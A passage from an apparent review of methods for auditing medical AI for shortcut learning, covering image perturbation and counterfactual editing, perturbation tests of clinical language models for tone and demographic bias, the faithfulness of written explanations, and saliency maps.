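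Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so selecting fewer images was not enough to reverse it. Among the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but persisted when the researchers chose the images with one family of networks and checked them with another. In pathology slides from two external hospitals, they found subsets with a reversed correlation that contained about 25% and 40% of the images.

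The MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes the finding more strongly than these numbers support. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across many models. It does not mean that the model that performed best internally was the worst on the subset, or that the models were inaccurate there.

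OODSelect also does not identify the cause. Some pleural conditions (diseases of the lining around the lungs) were more common in one of the chest X-ray subsets than in the full data. The subset also differed in its mix of patients by sex and race and in the share of images showing support devices. Any of these differences could be related to a shortcut, but the shortcut might equally involve something nobody recorded. Most hospitals could not train 1,800 models, although the researchers have published their subsets for others to use. A hospital with only a few candidate models can still compare them on the same external patients and closely examine the cases that the model with the best internal score gets wrong but a weaker one gets right.

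## Perturbation checks on medical images

When a model performs worse at a new hospital, auditors can seldom tell which cue caused the drop, because the new hospital differs from the old one in many ways. In a perturbation check, the auditor changes one thing in the image, such as a chest drain, and measures how much the model's output changes. Both versions of the image show the same patient, so differences between patients can't explain the result. It is hard to make an edit that changes only the cue and leaves an image that could plausibly come from a hospital.

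### Measuring the effect of a cue

If f(x) is the model's output for input x, such as a predicted risk, the effect of a cue is

effect = mean of [f(x with the cue) − f(x without the cue)].

The auditor also counts how many decisions flip, because a change in the risk usually affects a patient's care only if it crosses the model's threshold. These are the results for the two-cue model that uses both cues, with a threshold of 0.5:

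| Cue removed | Other cue | Risk before | Risk after | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trace | sign present | 0.97 | 0.31 | yes |
| trace | sign absent | 0.69 | 0.03 | yes |
| sign | trace present | 0.97 | 0.69 | no |
| sign | trace absent | 0.31 | 0.03 | no |

The trace has an effect of 0.665 and the sign 0.281. The sign changes the risk but never the decision. The auditor can discover this without patients from the two rare groups, because the edits create those cases.

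If a cue raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others, the changes cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also look at their spread. Changes in probability look small near 0 and 1, as with one of the marker swaps on COVID-19 X-rays.

Any edit might change the model's output, so the auditor needs control edits of the same size elsewhere in the image. If painting over a chest drain lowers the predicted risk by 0.30 on average, and painting over an equal area of plain tissue lowers it by 0.25, most of the drop comes from the painting itself rather than the loss of the drain.

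### Surgical ink on moles

The cleanest check is to change the real scene before taking the picture. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma-recognition network approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

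| Image | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms among the benign moles from 17 to 58. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, leaving most of the ranking intact.

The comparison is strong evidence that the network responded to the ink, since both versions were real photographs of the same lesion. Why it responded is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make sense if doctors mark the lesions that worry them. Cropping is a less precise edit than drawing on the skin. The cropped pictures gave better specificity than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink,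 such as cutting away surrounding skin.

Auditors can physically add or remove only a few cues before an image is taken. They can't insert a chest drain into a healthy person to audit a model, for example, so for most cues they have to edit the image.

### Hiding part of the image

Masking hides the part of the image that should show the disease, or everything except that part. The auditor has to know where the disease appears but doesn't need to suspect a particular cue. If a model still detects the disease when that part is hidden, it must be using something else in the image.

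Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, applied masking to 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They trained separate networks on full images, images without the lungs and images of the lungs alone. For each kind of masking, they used both the exact outline of the lungs and a rectangular box around them.

The network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion when the lungs were hidden, but 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. The fluid lies around the lungs, so a mask that follows their outline may leave some of it visible, and these results are therefore not clear proof of a shortcut. With everything inside the box visible, the AUC rose to 0.91. The network may have been using real evidence just outside the outline, along with anything else in that area.

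Hiding the whole box is a stricter test. New networks trained and tested on images with the box hidden still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Their scores show that the surroundings contain information about the label, but they don't show that the original network relied on it.

Sourget and colleagues also tested whether a person could diagnose disease from images with the lungs hidden. A radiology resident identified only two of 35 cases. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask covered only the lungs. The resident saw few images and did not know the direction of the X-ray, but the result supports the view that the networks were using something other than the usual signs of disease.

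The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on photographs without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 with an exact mask and 0.44 with a box, compared with 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone. But a model can look in the right place and still use the wrong property. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in one diagnostic group only, the AUC of the disc-only network reached 1.0 after the smallest enlargement. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. (Doctors compare the disc with the cup, the hollow at its centre.)

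The shape of a mask can become a cue, and its boundary can cut out medical evidence. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), two kinds of network detected abnormalities less well when masks closely followed the lungs, and masks with a wider margin restored part of the lost performance. A drop in performance after tight masking therefore doesn't prove that the model had relied on a shortcut.

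*Beyond Classification* (2026) used masking to study a network's embeddings of breast ultrasound images. A silhouette score measured how well the embeddings separated the diagnoses, with 1 meaning perfect separation. The score was 0.751 for whole images, 0.631 for the background alone and 0.250 for the lesion alone. This suggests that the network learned a lot from the background, but a blanked-out lesion can leave behind an outline that may itself be informative. Using the same mask shape in every image would help to rule this out.

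### Adding objects and changing image quality

When auditors suspect that a model relies on a particular object, they can add it to images or remove it. The position of the edit can matter as much as the object. To test a program that grades diabetic retinopathy, *Look at What Matters* (2026) added a white marker to the corner of eye photographs, an area outside the retina that the program was supposed to ignore. But when the program used a simple threshold to separate the retina from the border, the share of the marker's area that it counted as retina rose from 0.3% to 69.6%.

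Keeping only the largest connected region excluded the marker in the corner and made the program almost insensitive to it, without retraining. Markers inside the retina remained a problem, which an auditor who tested only the corner would have missed. A change to the training made the program more resistant to these markers on one dataset but didn't work consistently on others.

Changes to contrast, brightness or resolution are easy to make and repeat exactly. They can show whether a model depends on a property that varies between scanners, but they may also destroy medical evidence. Blurring an X-ray can erase a thin fracture line, so a lower score for a patient with a fracture is expected. If blurring raises a healthy patient's score, the model may have learned to associate poor image quality with disease, perhaps because sicker patients are more often X-rayed with portable machines, which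 produce blurrier images.

### Editing with a diffusion model

Removing a disease while leaving a chest drain in place is too complicated for a simple edit. Auditors can instead generate a counterfactual image, a version of a real image with one property altered and the rest meant to stay the same. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *RadEdit* with a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing random noise in many small steps. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays.

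RadEdit adds noise to a real X-ray and keeps a record of each step. It then removes the noise while a text prompt, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", steers the result towards a healthy image. The auditor supplies two masks. The prompt acts only inside the edit mask, which covers the disease. After each denoising step, RadEdit restores the area inside the keep mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, so the edit doesn't leave a hard border.

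The researchers discarded edits that did not match the requested change. They measured the match with a network that embeds images and text in the same space, comparing the direction in which the image's embedding had moved with the direction in which its description's embedding had moved.

In one experiment, a classifier was trained on COVID-19 cases from Spain and negative cases from Boston. The researchers removed the signs of COVID-19 from the Spanish X-rays but left the markers and other traces of their origin. In another, they edited out collapsed lungs but left the chest drains. For each disease, they also tested a second classifier, trained in a way that made these cues less useful as shortcuts.

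| Classifier | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, labels linked to hospital | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, all cases from Spain | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on the linked data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline the collapse and any drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

All the edited images were meant to be free of the disease, so accuracy on them measures specificity. The first COVID-19 classifier still labelled about 94% of them positive. The second classifiers serve as controls, because they should also have failed if the editing had left the disease behind or made every image look ill. The control works well for COVID-19 but less well for collapsed lungs, where the second classifier's accuracy still fell by 12 percentage points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this drop to a mild remaining dependence on drains, although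 flaws in the edits could also contribute.

The real test set contained only 16 X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung, and the researchers made about 630 more by editing images. However, someone first had to suspect that the model relied on the drains, and then outline them. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet find possible failures on its own.

### When the editor changes too much

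The main objection to these checks is that the editing itself, rather than the cue, may change the model's output. An edited image may look unlike any real one, or the edit may have changed something besides the cue. Image generators learn from hospital data, so they can learn the same misleading correlations as the classifiers they help to test.

An edit that removes more than intended can make a bad model look safe. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE, an older editing method without masks, to edit a collapsed lung out of an image, it also removed the chest drain. A classifier that relied entirely on drains would then correctly label the edited image healthy, and the auditor might conclude that it had relied on the lung.

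Unwanted changes can also make a model look worse than it is. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added single diseases to normal chest X-rays and tested four existing classifiers on the edited images. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning. But for most other diseases, 35% to 50% of the edits also produced an unrequested enlarged heart, so a classifier that reported one in those images may have been right.

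Two of the classifiers also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease the editor had added. They may have learned that ill patients often have several diseases, or they may have reacted to traces of the editing. Comparing edited X-rays with untouched originals can't distinguish between these explanations. A better baseline would be the same X-ray run through the editor with no disease added.

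The researchers also trained a new classifier on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its AUC on external data improved for five of six diseases. This result is more persuasive because recognising edited images does not help a classifier on real ones, but the extra variety in the training data could also have produced the improvement.

*PRISM* (2025) has a similar ambiguity. A classifier continued to report medical devices after the image editor had removed them from X-rays, probably because devices and effusions often occur together in the dataset. Retraining on edited images corrected the error in the example shown, but the retrained classifier might have learned to recognise the edits.

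Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, describe three checks on an editor:

- Composition: asking for no change should return the original image.
- Reversibility: making a change and then undoing it should also return the original.
- Effectiveness: separate classifiers should detect the requested change and no change in other properties.

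When an image editor changed the apparent viewing direction of X-rays, a separate classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of cases. Other classifiers' outputs on the edited images matched the patient's original sex in 94.8% of cases and original effusion status in only 72.6%. The effusion figure includes that classifier's own mistakes, so an auditor would have to compare it with the classifier's accuracy on unedited images. The separate classifiers may also use shortcuts, which is a good reason for clinicians to review a sample of the edits.

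Clinicians can judge whether images look real, but they can't rule out changes too faint for them to see that a network could still detect. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. That is a better test of realism than the one in *RoentMod*, where two readers judged 93% of 800 edits realistic but saw no real X-rays for comparison.

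Even a good image-editing model sometimes produces faulty images. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that 93.5% of 2,400 requested edits passed its combined validity test. At that failure rate, faulty images alone could account for a flip rate of up to 6.5%, so an auditor should inspect the images whose predictions flipped before drawing conclusions from a small effect.

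Auditors can also check edited images against real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared the change in performance on edited chest X-rays with the change on real X-rays from another scanner or from patients of the other sex. Performance moved in the same direction on edited and real images in every comparison between scanners and in 83% of those between sexes. Simpler perturbations were less reliable and failed to predict a case in which performance improved on the other scanner. These results support using edited images to estimate a model's average performance, though the average could be right even if some individual edits are wrong.

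### Letting a generator propose the cue

In the checks described so far, the auditor chooses what to change. A generator can also search for changes that alter a classifier's output, and people can then work out what changed. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to audit five classifiers, two of them from phone apps, that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. The study later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

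The researchers trained two generators for each classifier, one on 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) and the other on 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator made two versions of an image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Training rewarded the generators for keeping both versions realistic and close to the original. The researchers also modified an earlier technique so that the generators would learn to change only properties that moved the classifier's output in the desired direction.

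Comparing the two generated versions with each other, instead of with the original, helps control for changes the generator makes to every image. If it blurs every image slightly, both versions have the blur, so it won't appear as a difference.

Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of image pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. Without a fixed list of attributes, they could report cues that nobody had suspected.

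The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which is medically reasonable. The dermatologists also noticed differences in the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair, brown spots and pinkness. Some of these differences had opposite effects in different classifiers. A pinker background made DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model, more likely to classify a lesion as benign, but made the phone app Scanoma more likely to classify it as malignant.

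The researchers then tested colour directly by shifting it computationally in all 20,260 dermatoscope images, without using a generator. The classifiers' outputs moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' findings, with DeepDerm's output falling by as much as 0.17. A change in lighting or camera settings could therefore affect the diagnosis. The researchers did not test most of the other proposed attributes this way, because no simple calculation can change skin texture or hair without affecting anything else.

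The number of pairs that differ in an attribute does not measure its effect on the classifier. Dermatologists noticed a pinker background in 42% of the pairs for a classifier modelled on a competition winner, more often than for any other classifier, but DeepDerm's output changed the most when the researchers altered the background colour. An attribute may appear often because it is easy for the generator to change or easy for people to notice.

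*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image for an audit is one that is close to the original but that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it isn't the most realistic. Its method constructs the changes from explanations of the classifier's own decisions, without a generator, so it doesn't import a generator's correlations. But a dermatologist may be unable to describe an unrealistic change, and such a change may never appear in a clinic's photos.

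Realistic images can be ambiguous too. In the dermatology audit, the malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, especially those for the competition-style classifier, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The dermatologists could not tell whether the change represented darker skin or poorer lighting. Telling these apart would require photographs of the same people under different lighting, and of people with different skin tones under the same lighting. The audit could also miss cues that were rare in the images, such as patches on the skin, and any change too subtle for a dermatologist to see.

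## Testing clinical language models and image-text models

An auditor can change a written case by retyping a sentence, whereas changing a chest X-ray convincingly requires masks, generators and controls for the editing itself. Perturbation checks therefore suit large language models, general-purpose networks trained on huge amounts of text, which doctors and patients now consult about symptoms, test results and treatment. Many of these models also accept images. The hard part is deciding which changes should not affect the answer, and separating their effects from random variation in the model's answers.

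### What is different about a general model

The developers of a fracture-detection program know which X-rays they trained it on, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5, so they can't measure which cues in the data predicted the answers. They also can't be sure that a test case is new to the model, because many medical quiz questions are online with their answers.

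A general model is also used for many tasks. Epic, which supplies hospital record software, has used GPT-4 to help with clinical notes and messages to patients, and the same model can suggest a diagnosis or advise someone at home. Abinitha Gourabathina, who studies these models at MIT, told MIT News that they are often tested on exam questions "but then used in tasks that are pretty far from that". A good result on one task may not hold for another, because a patient's insurance status matters in a letter about billing but not in deciding whether a wrist is broken. Results may also not hold for the next version of the model, and users of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, can't choose which model answers them.

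Irrelevant cues in text include spelling, tone, layout, the order of answer options and mentions of the patient's background. The apparent authority of a statement can also be a cue. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when the prompt included an assertively worded outside opinion. According to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), errors in realistic discharge notes misled 20 language models more easily than errors in social media conversations. Trusting a discharge note more than a social media conversation is usually sensible, but it does harm when the note is wrong.

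### A test step by step

The auditor chooses one decision, such as whether the patient should see a doctor today, and writes two versions of each case that differ in a single respect. Clinicians who have not seen the model's answers then compare the versions and discard any pair for which the right decision differs. This check matters most when another language model rewrites the cases. If told to make a patient sound hesitant, that model can change "chest pain" to "maybe a bit of chest pain", which also describes a milder symptom.

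Next, the auditor submits each version several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so two runs of the same text can produce opposite advice. The auditor attributes disagreement between versions to the rewriting only when it exceeds the disagreement between runs of the same version.

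Suppose an auditor rewrites 100 cases in an anxious tone. If the model recommends a visit with probability p for one text and q for another, the two answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

| Cases | Visit recommended, original | Visit recommended, anxious | Two runs of the original differ | Original and anxious differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 clear | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 borderline | 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
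| 10 sensitive to tone | 90% | 40% | 18% | 58% |
| all 100 | 93% | 88% | 10.2% | 14.2% |

If an auditor ran each version once, about 14 of every 100 recommendations would differ between the original and anxious versions, but not all of these changes would be due to tone. About 10 would have changed if the auditor had asked the original question again, which leaves an excess of 4 percentage points. Part of this excess arises because the model is less consistent on the anxious versions, where two runs differ 13.2% of the time. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two versions, 11.7%, from the disagreement between them leaves 2.5 points.

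The direction of the change matters more to a hospital. When the tone is anxious, the model tells five fewer patients in every hundred to see a doctor. The auditor should still report the excess disagreement, because opposite changes cancel out in the average, as they do with edited images.

Finding out which cases are sensitive takes many runs. If a model makes the recommendation in nine of ten runs of the original and four of ten runs of the anxious version, the p-value is 0.06, so even a shift this large is not quite significant for a single patient.

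### Typos, tone and extra spaces

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, applied this kind of test to messages from cancer patients, built around summaries that GPT-4 had generated, and to health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes that should not affect treatment and tested four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Each model answered every message three times. The researchers then extracted yes-or-no answers on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

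These are some of the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the rate for rerunning the original message:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
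| typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| all capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

(The last column covers only messages that a clinician also answered, so its values can exceed those in the column before it.) The advice on visits and resources changed less. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the changes must have corrected some answers and spoiled others. An audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the patients whom the models wrongly told to stay at home.

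The rerun baseline makes this study more convincing than a simple count of changed answers would be, but it can hide changes in the advice. If a model's answers to the original message are evenly split, subtracting the disagreement between reruns from the rate of changed answers gives zero, no matter how much the rewriting changes the advice.

A bigger concern is that the smaller Llama model, itself one of the models under test, wrote four of the nine kinds of rewrite and converted every model's answers to yes or no. The colourful rewrites also lengthened the messages by 10% to 15%. The researchers checked the rewrites and conversions by hand. More reassuringly, simple text-editing rules produced the other five kinds, including the typos and spaces, and these also altered the advice.

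The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, and all seven of the changes they tried lowered accuracy, by about 7% on average. The average drop was 7.5% for plain written cases and 7.6% for conversations of several turns, which doesn't support their claim that conversation makes the problem worse.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, which are newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on one of the study's indices from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop among the four. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement. All four models did equally well at recognising which problem was most urgent. Sensitivity to wording therefore persists in newer models, but it depends on both the model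 and the task.

### Labels for the patient

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* that varied only the patient's social background. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, adds that the models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. It reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple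 comparisons.

With so many outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its p-value. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) report effect sizes from a smaller test of the same kind in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*. They submitted 100 cases to ten models, with 33 labels and an unlabelled control. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control, and 1.49 times as high for patients with low incomes. If a model recommended the assessment for 20% of unlabelled cases, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean recommending it for 29% of cases labelled Black and unhoused.

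The 136,000 responses amount to one per combination of model, case, label and question. That is enough to estimate an average effect, because the randomness evens out over 1,000 answers per label and question, but not to identify which patients' advice the label changed.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their emergency test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and, in *New Model, Old Risks?*, report no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-5's answers for labelled and unlabelled cases is more informative, since a model that recommended screening for nearly everyone would also come close to 100%.

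Such effects vary in direction. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and judged women to need less pain medication.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of race or gender. The researchers ran 60 cases in January 2026, when the service apparently used a version of GPT-5-mini. They combined four factors in all 16 possible ways: the patient's race, the patient's gender, an obstacle to getting care, and an anchoring statement, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

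In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with the anchoring statement and 3.3% without it. The null result for race does not rule out a large effect. Among clearly urgent cases, the odds of advice that was not urgent enough could have been anywhere from half as high to 7.5 times as high for Black patients. The prompts also mentioned race only when the patient was Black, so the test could not separate the effect of being Black from that of mentioning race at all.

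The same study found that laboratory values and vital signs could affect whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line message, a cue that few auditors would have listed in advance. The message is supposed to appear when a user may be suicidal. In one scenario, where the user had a suicide method in mind, it appeared in all 16 versions without the measurements and in none of the 16 that included them. In another scenario, it appeared more often with the measurements (16 of 16) than without them (7 of 16), so removing the measurements would not be a reliable fix.

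### When the answer ought to change

Some answers should change with the patient's age, sex or housing status. Stomach pain in a 25-year-old woman raises the possibility of pregnancy, and a patient without housing can't follow advice to rest at home. Studies use several methods to separate such cases from bias, but none does so completely.

The simplest way to avoid counting justified changes in a model's answers as errors is to leave out cases in which the attribute being tested obviously matters. Gourabathina's team removed conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which cut the exam-style cases from 2,000 to 1,333. But sex also affects how common many ordinary diseases are, so some of the remaining changes in answers could still be justified. Comparing the answers with a clinician's helps more, because it identifies the patients whom a model wrongly told to stay at home. Ramaswamy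 and colleagues allowed for reasonable disagreement by accepting two answers in borderline cases.

Researchers can also give the altered cases to people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students read 800 versions of cases. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers compared the students with the same four models as before, but with a larger version of Palmyra-Med, and concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students.

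That conclusion rests on the models' low mutual information between answers to the original and altered cases. As the paper defines it, this measure can't exceed the uncertainty in the answers. A model that recommends managing at home for 2% of patients can reach at most 0.14 bits, even if it never changes an answer, while readers who recommend it for 40% could reach 0.97. The models almost never recommended managing at home, and the students did so far more often, so the models' low figure may have little to do with gender or style.

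Format changes affected the students more. When they read a conversation or summary written by a language model instead of the original case, they recommended fewer resources and more care at home. Rewriting can lose clinical details, so some of the students may have been right to change their answers. Their answers are useful for comparison but are a poor standard of correctness, because the students agreed with one another only moderately and human readers have their own biases.

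Bias can explain some of the findings on patient labels more easily than others. A low income is no medical reason to skip a CT scan. Mental health assessments for unhoused patients are harder to judge. Mental illness is more common among people without housing, so an assessment could help them, but it could also distract a doctor from a bowel disease. Before anyone sees the model's answers, the auditor should ask clinicians whether each label ought to change the recommendation and in which direction.

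### Taking away the image

To test a model that accepts both text and images, an auditor can remove the image and check whether the model still answers correctly. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Clinicians helped select 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing among the five options would be correct 20% of the time.

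| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | Image essential, with image | Image essential, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
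| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

(A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly on both journals' questions even with the images.)

Clinicians judged most of the JAMA questions answerable from the text, so the high scores without images on those questions are not evidence of a shortcut. The 175 selected questions are a better test, and four of the models clearly beat chance on them. GPT-4o often refused to answer, as a doctor should without the image, but it scored far below chance because the scoring counted each refusal as an error.

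To find out how the models did this, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of chance, once all four were replaced. Its earlier advantage therefore depended on the original set of options. It may have recognised the set from its training data, or followed a rule of thumb such as choosing the option that most resembles the others. With the image, the same replacement raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9% because irrelevant options are easy to rule out, so a benchmark score depends partly on the choice of wrong options.

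The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the sensible choice when the image is missing. This raised accuracy without the image by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and by nearly 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but lowered it by 3 for o3. Ruling out one option raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, so most of the models apparently eliminated "Unknown" instead of choosing it.

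The evidence on answer order is weaker. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images by 5.7 points (ten questions) but raised its accuracy with images by 4.6 points (eight questions). Gu and colleagues attribute the fall to reliance on the options' positions and suggest that the rise may be chance. But the fall is of similar size and could also be chance, and o4-mini's score without images did not change. Rerunning the questions in their original order would show how much the scores vary without shuffling.

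In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers think the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But a model that ignored the new images and kept its old answers would have scored close to zero, so these models followed the new image in about half of the cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Counting how many of the wrong answers were the previously correct options would help to separate the two explanations.

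### Whether written reasoning reveals the cue

Language models can explain their answers, and many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more robust than conventional models to distribution shift and missing data in emergency triage, and they count the ability to provide explanations as another advantage. An explanation would be most useful to an auditor if it named the cue that determined the answer.

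A perturbation test can check whether a model's explanations mention the words that changed its recommendations. Suppose that adding the word "unhoused" to 100 cases raises the number of recommended mental health assessments from 40 to 60, and only five of the 60 explanations mention housing. Then at least 15 of the 20 additional recommendations have explanations that don't mention housing, even though adding "unhoused" caused them.

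The medical evidence is weaker than such a test would provide. Gu and colleagues read models' explanations and found correct answers supported by false reasoning, including descriptions of features in images that the models had not received. Those descriptions can't explain how the models reached their answers. The researchers give examples but no rate, and they obtained some of the examples by asking for reasons after the model had answered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

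A model's explanation can include the right evidence even when its advice doesn't match that evidence. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health often mentioned dangerous findings in its explanation and then reassured the patient. In an asthma case that physicians considered an emergency, 28 of 32 responses recommended less urgent care, even though the prompt asked for the explanation before the recommendation. Patients at home probably would not catch this mistake by reading the explanation, though a doctor might.

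An auditor can still use explanations to find cues to test. The five explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues quote for the asthma case all mention that the patient was not using the extra muscles people need when they struggle to breathe. The auditor could delete that detail and run the case again several times. If the advice stayed the same, the detail probably did not keep the urgency low, even though all five explanations mentioned it.

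## Inspecting what the model encodes and relies on

Written explanations give an auditor some cues to test. An image network produces no written explanations, but an auditor with access to the network itself, not just its outputs, can compute which parts of an image influenced the output and examine the network's internal values. These methods work well for checking a suspected cue but much less well for discovering an unanticipated one.

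### Saliency maps

A saliency map takes one image and one of the network's possible answers, and scores every pixel by its influence on that answer. The simplest version uses the gradient. For pixel i with brightness xᵢ and output f,

saliency = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast the output changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals while passing the gradient back through the network.

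A saliency map shows where the network is sensitive, but a person has to work out which property of that region matters. For the glaucoma network that responded to the size of the optic disc, a map highlighting the disc would have looked reassuring. The map also depends on the image chosen. If a network has a detector for chest drains but the image contains no drain, the detector may be inactive and pass back no gradient, so the map won't reveal that the network relies on drains.

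Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps on networks with planted shortcuts. The networks estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays or graded arthritis from knee X-rays. The researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images into the cue's class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue.

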